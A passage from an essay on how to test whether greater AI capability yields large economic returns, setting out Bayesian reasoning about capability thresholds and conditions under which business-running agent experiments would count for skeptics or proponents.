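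Skeptics can answer that people could use this objection to demand precautions against any danger they can imagine. Separating what people believe from what they should do avoids this problem. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1%, long before anyone is convinced the loss will happen. Skeptics could therefore support the pause in frontier development that Lifland and colleagues call for without accepting their view of returns to intelligence. The two sides would still need some agreement about the probability of catastrophe and what would be lost by pausing.

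Testing systems at each new level of ability would also reduce the delay. Researchers could plot how much each increase improved the systems' results, then predict the next system's result before its developer finished training it. They would still be extrapolating, but only by one step rather than from human geniuses to superintelligence. If the predictions kept missing in the same direction, one side would have early evidence that it might be wrong.

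### A threshold beyond the last test

A proponent can always say that large effects will begin just above the ability of the strongest system tested, and no finite series of tests can rule this out. The problem already affects forecasts of AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would mean AI had fully automated coding. They now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers.

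Tests can still make a threshold less likely, if proponents say beforehand where they expect it. Suppose a proponent is 80% sure that there is a threshold and thinks it equally likely to lie at any of ten increasing levels of ability. Each level then has a probability of 0.08. If systems at the first five levels show no jump, the proponent's belief in a threshold falls to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67

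It falls to 0.44 after eight levels and to zero after all ten. A proponent who then adds an eleventh level has changed the prediction.

Proponents can legitimately put most of the probability on the highest levels, and some might because they expect little gain until AI can replace human researchers entirely. But then they can't also treat modest gains at the lower levels as strong support, since on their view those gains would have little to do with that threshold.

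### What would make a flat result count

If the most capable systems in the business test earned no more than human teams, skeptics would call this a sign of low returns to intelligence, while proponents could say the agents weren't capable enough. At the moment, proponents would often be right. Wiblin reports that AI systems finish Vending-Bench 2 with about $10,000, while the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. More skill would earn more money in that simulation, so an agent that falls so far short of it isn't ready to test whether skill earns more in the real world.

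Experimenters in other fields check that their equipment can detect an effect by testing it on positive controls, cases where they already know the effect exists. An agent could similarly qualify for the main test by beating strong human players in several unfamiliar simulations where better play is known to earn more and everyone follows the same ethical rules. If it then ran real businesses no better than people do, the most likely explanation would be something about the businesses rather than the agent.

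Exams made up of separate tasks would not be enough. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Models that do very well on such tasks still struggle to run a business, so proponents could still blame a failure on the agent's limitations even if it had passed the exam.

For a flat result to count, proponents would have to stop objecting that an agent that had qualified for the test was not a real agent. They would also have to drop any probability they had placed on a threshold within the tested range. If they think the software around the model might fail, they should ask for a second version before the test starts, because blaming the software afterwards would only be an excuse.

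Skeptics would have to stop citing failures by unqualified agents, including the losses at the café and the shop, as evidence of low returns to intelligence. They also couldn't choose a business that can earn little however well it is run, and then cite its small earnings as evidence. They would need to name the obstacle they expect to stop the agents, such as licenses or customers' trust, so that everyone could check whether it did.

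Most importantly, skeptics would have to accept that rising profits would have counted against them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in AI should not make readers more skeptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI advances quickly. That is reasonable for a benchmark score or a proof, but they would have to make an exception for this test. They have partly done so in their guide, which describes plans to track when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work and says that crossing those thresholds would put much more strain on their claims about barriers outside the technology.
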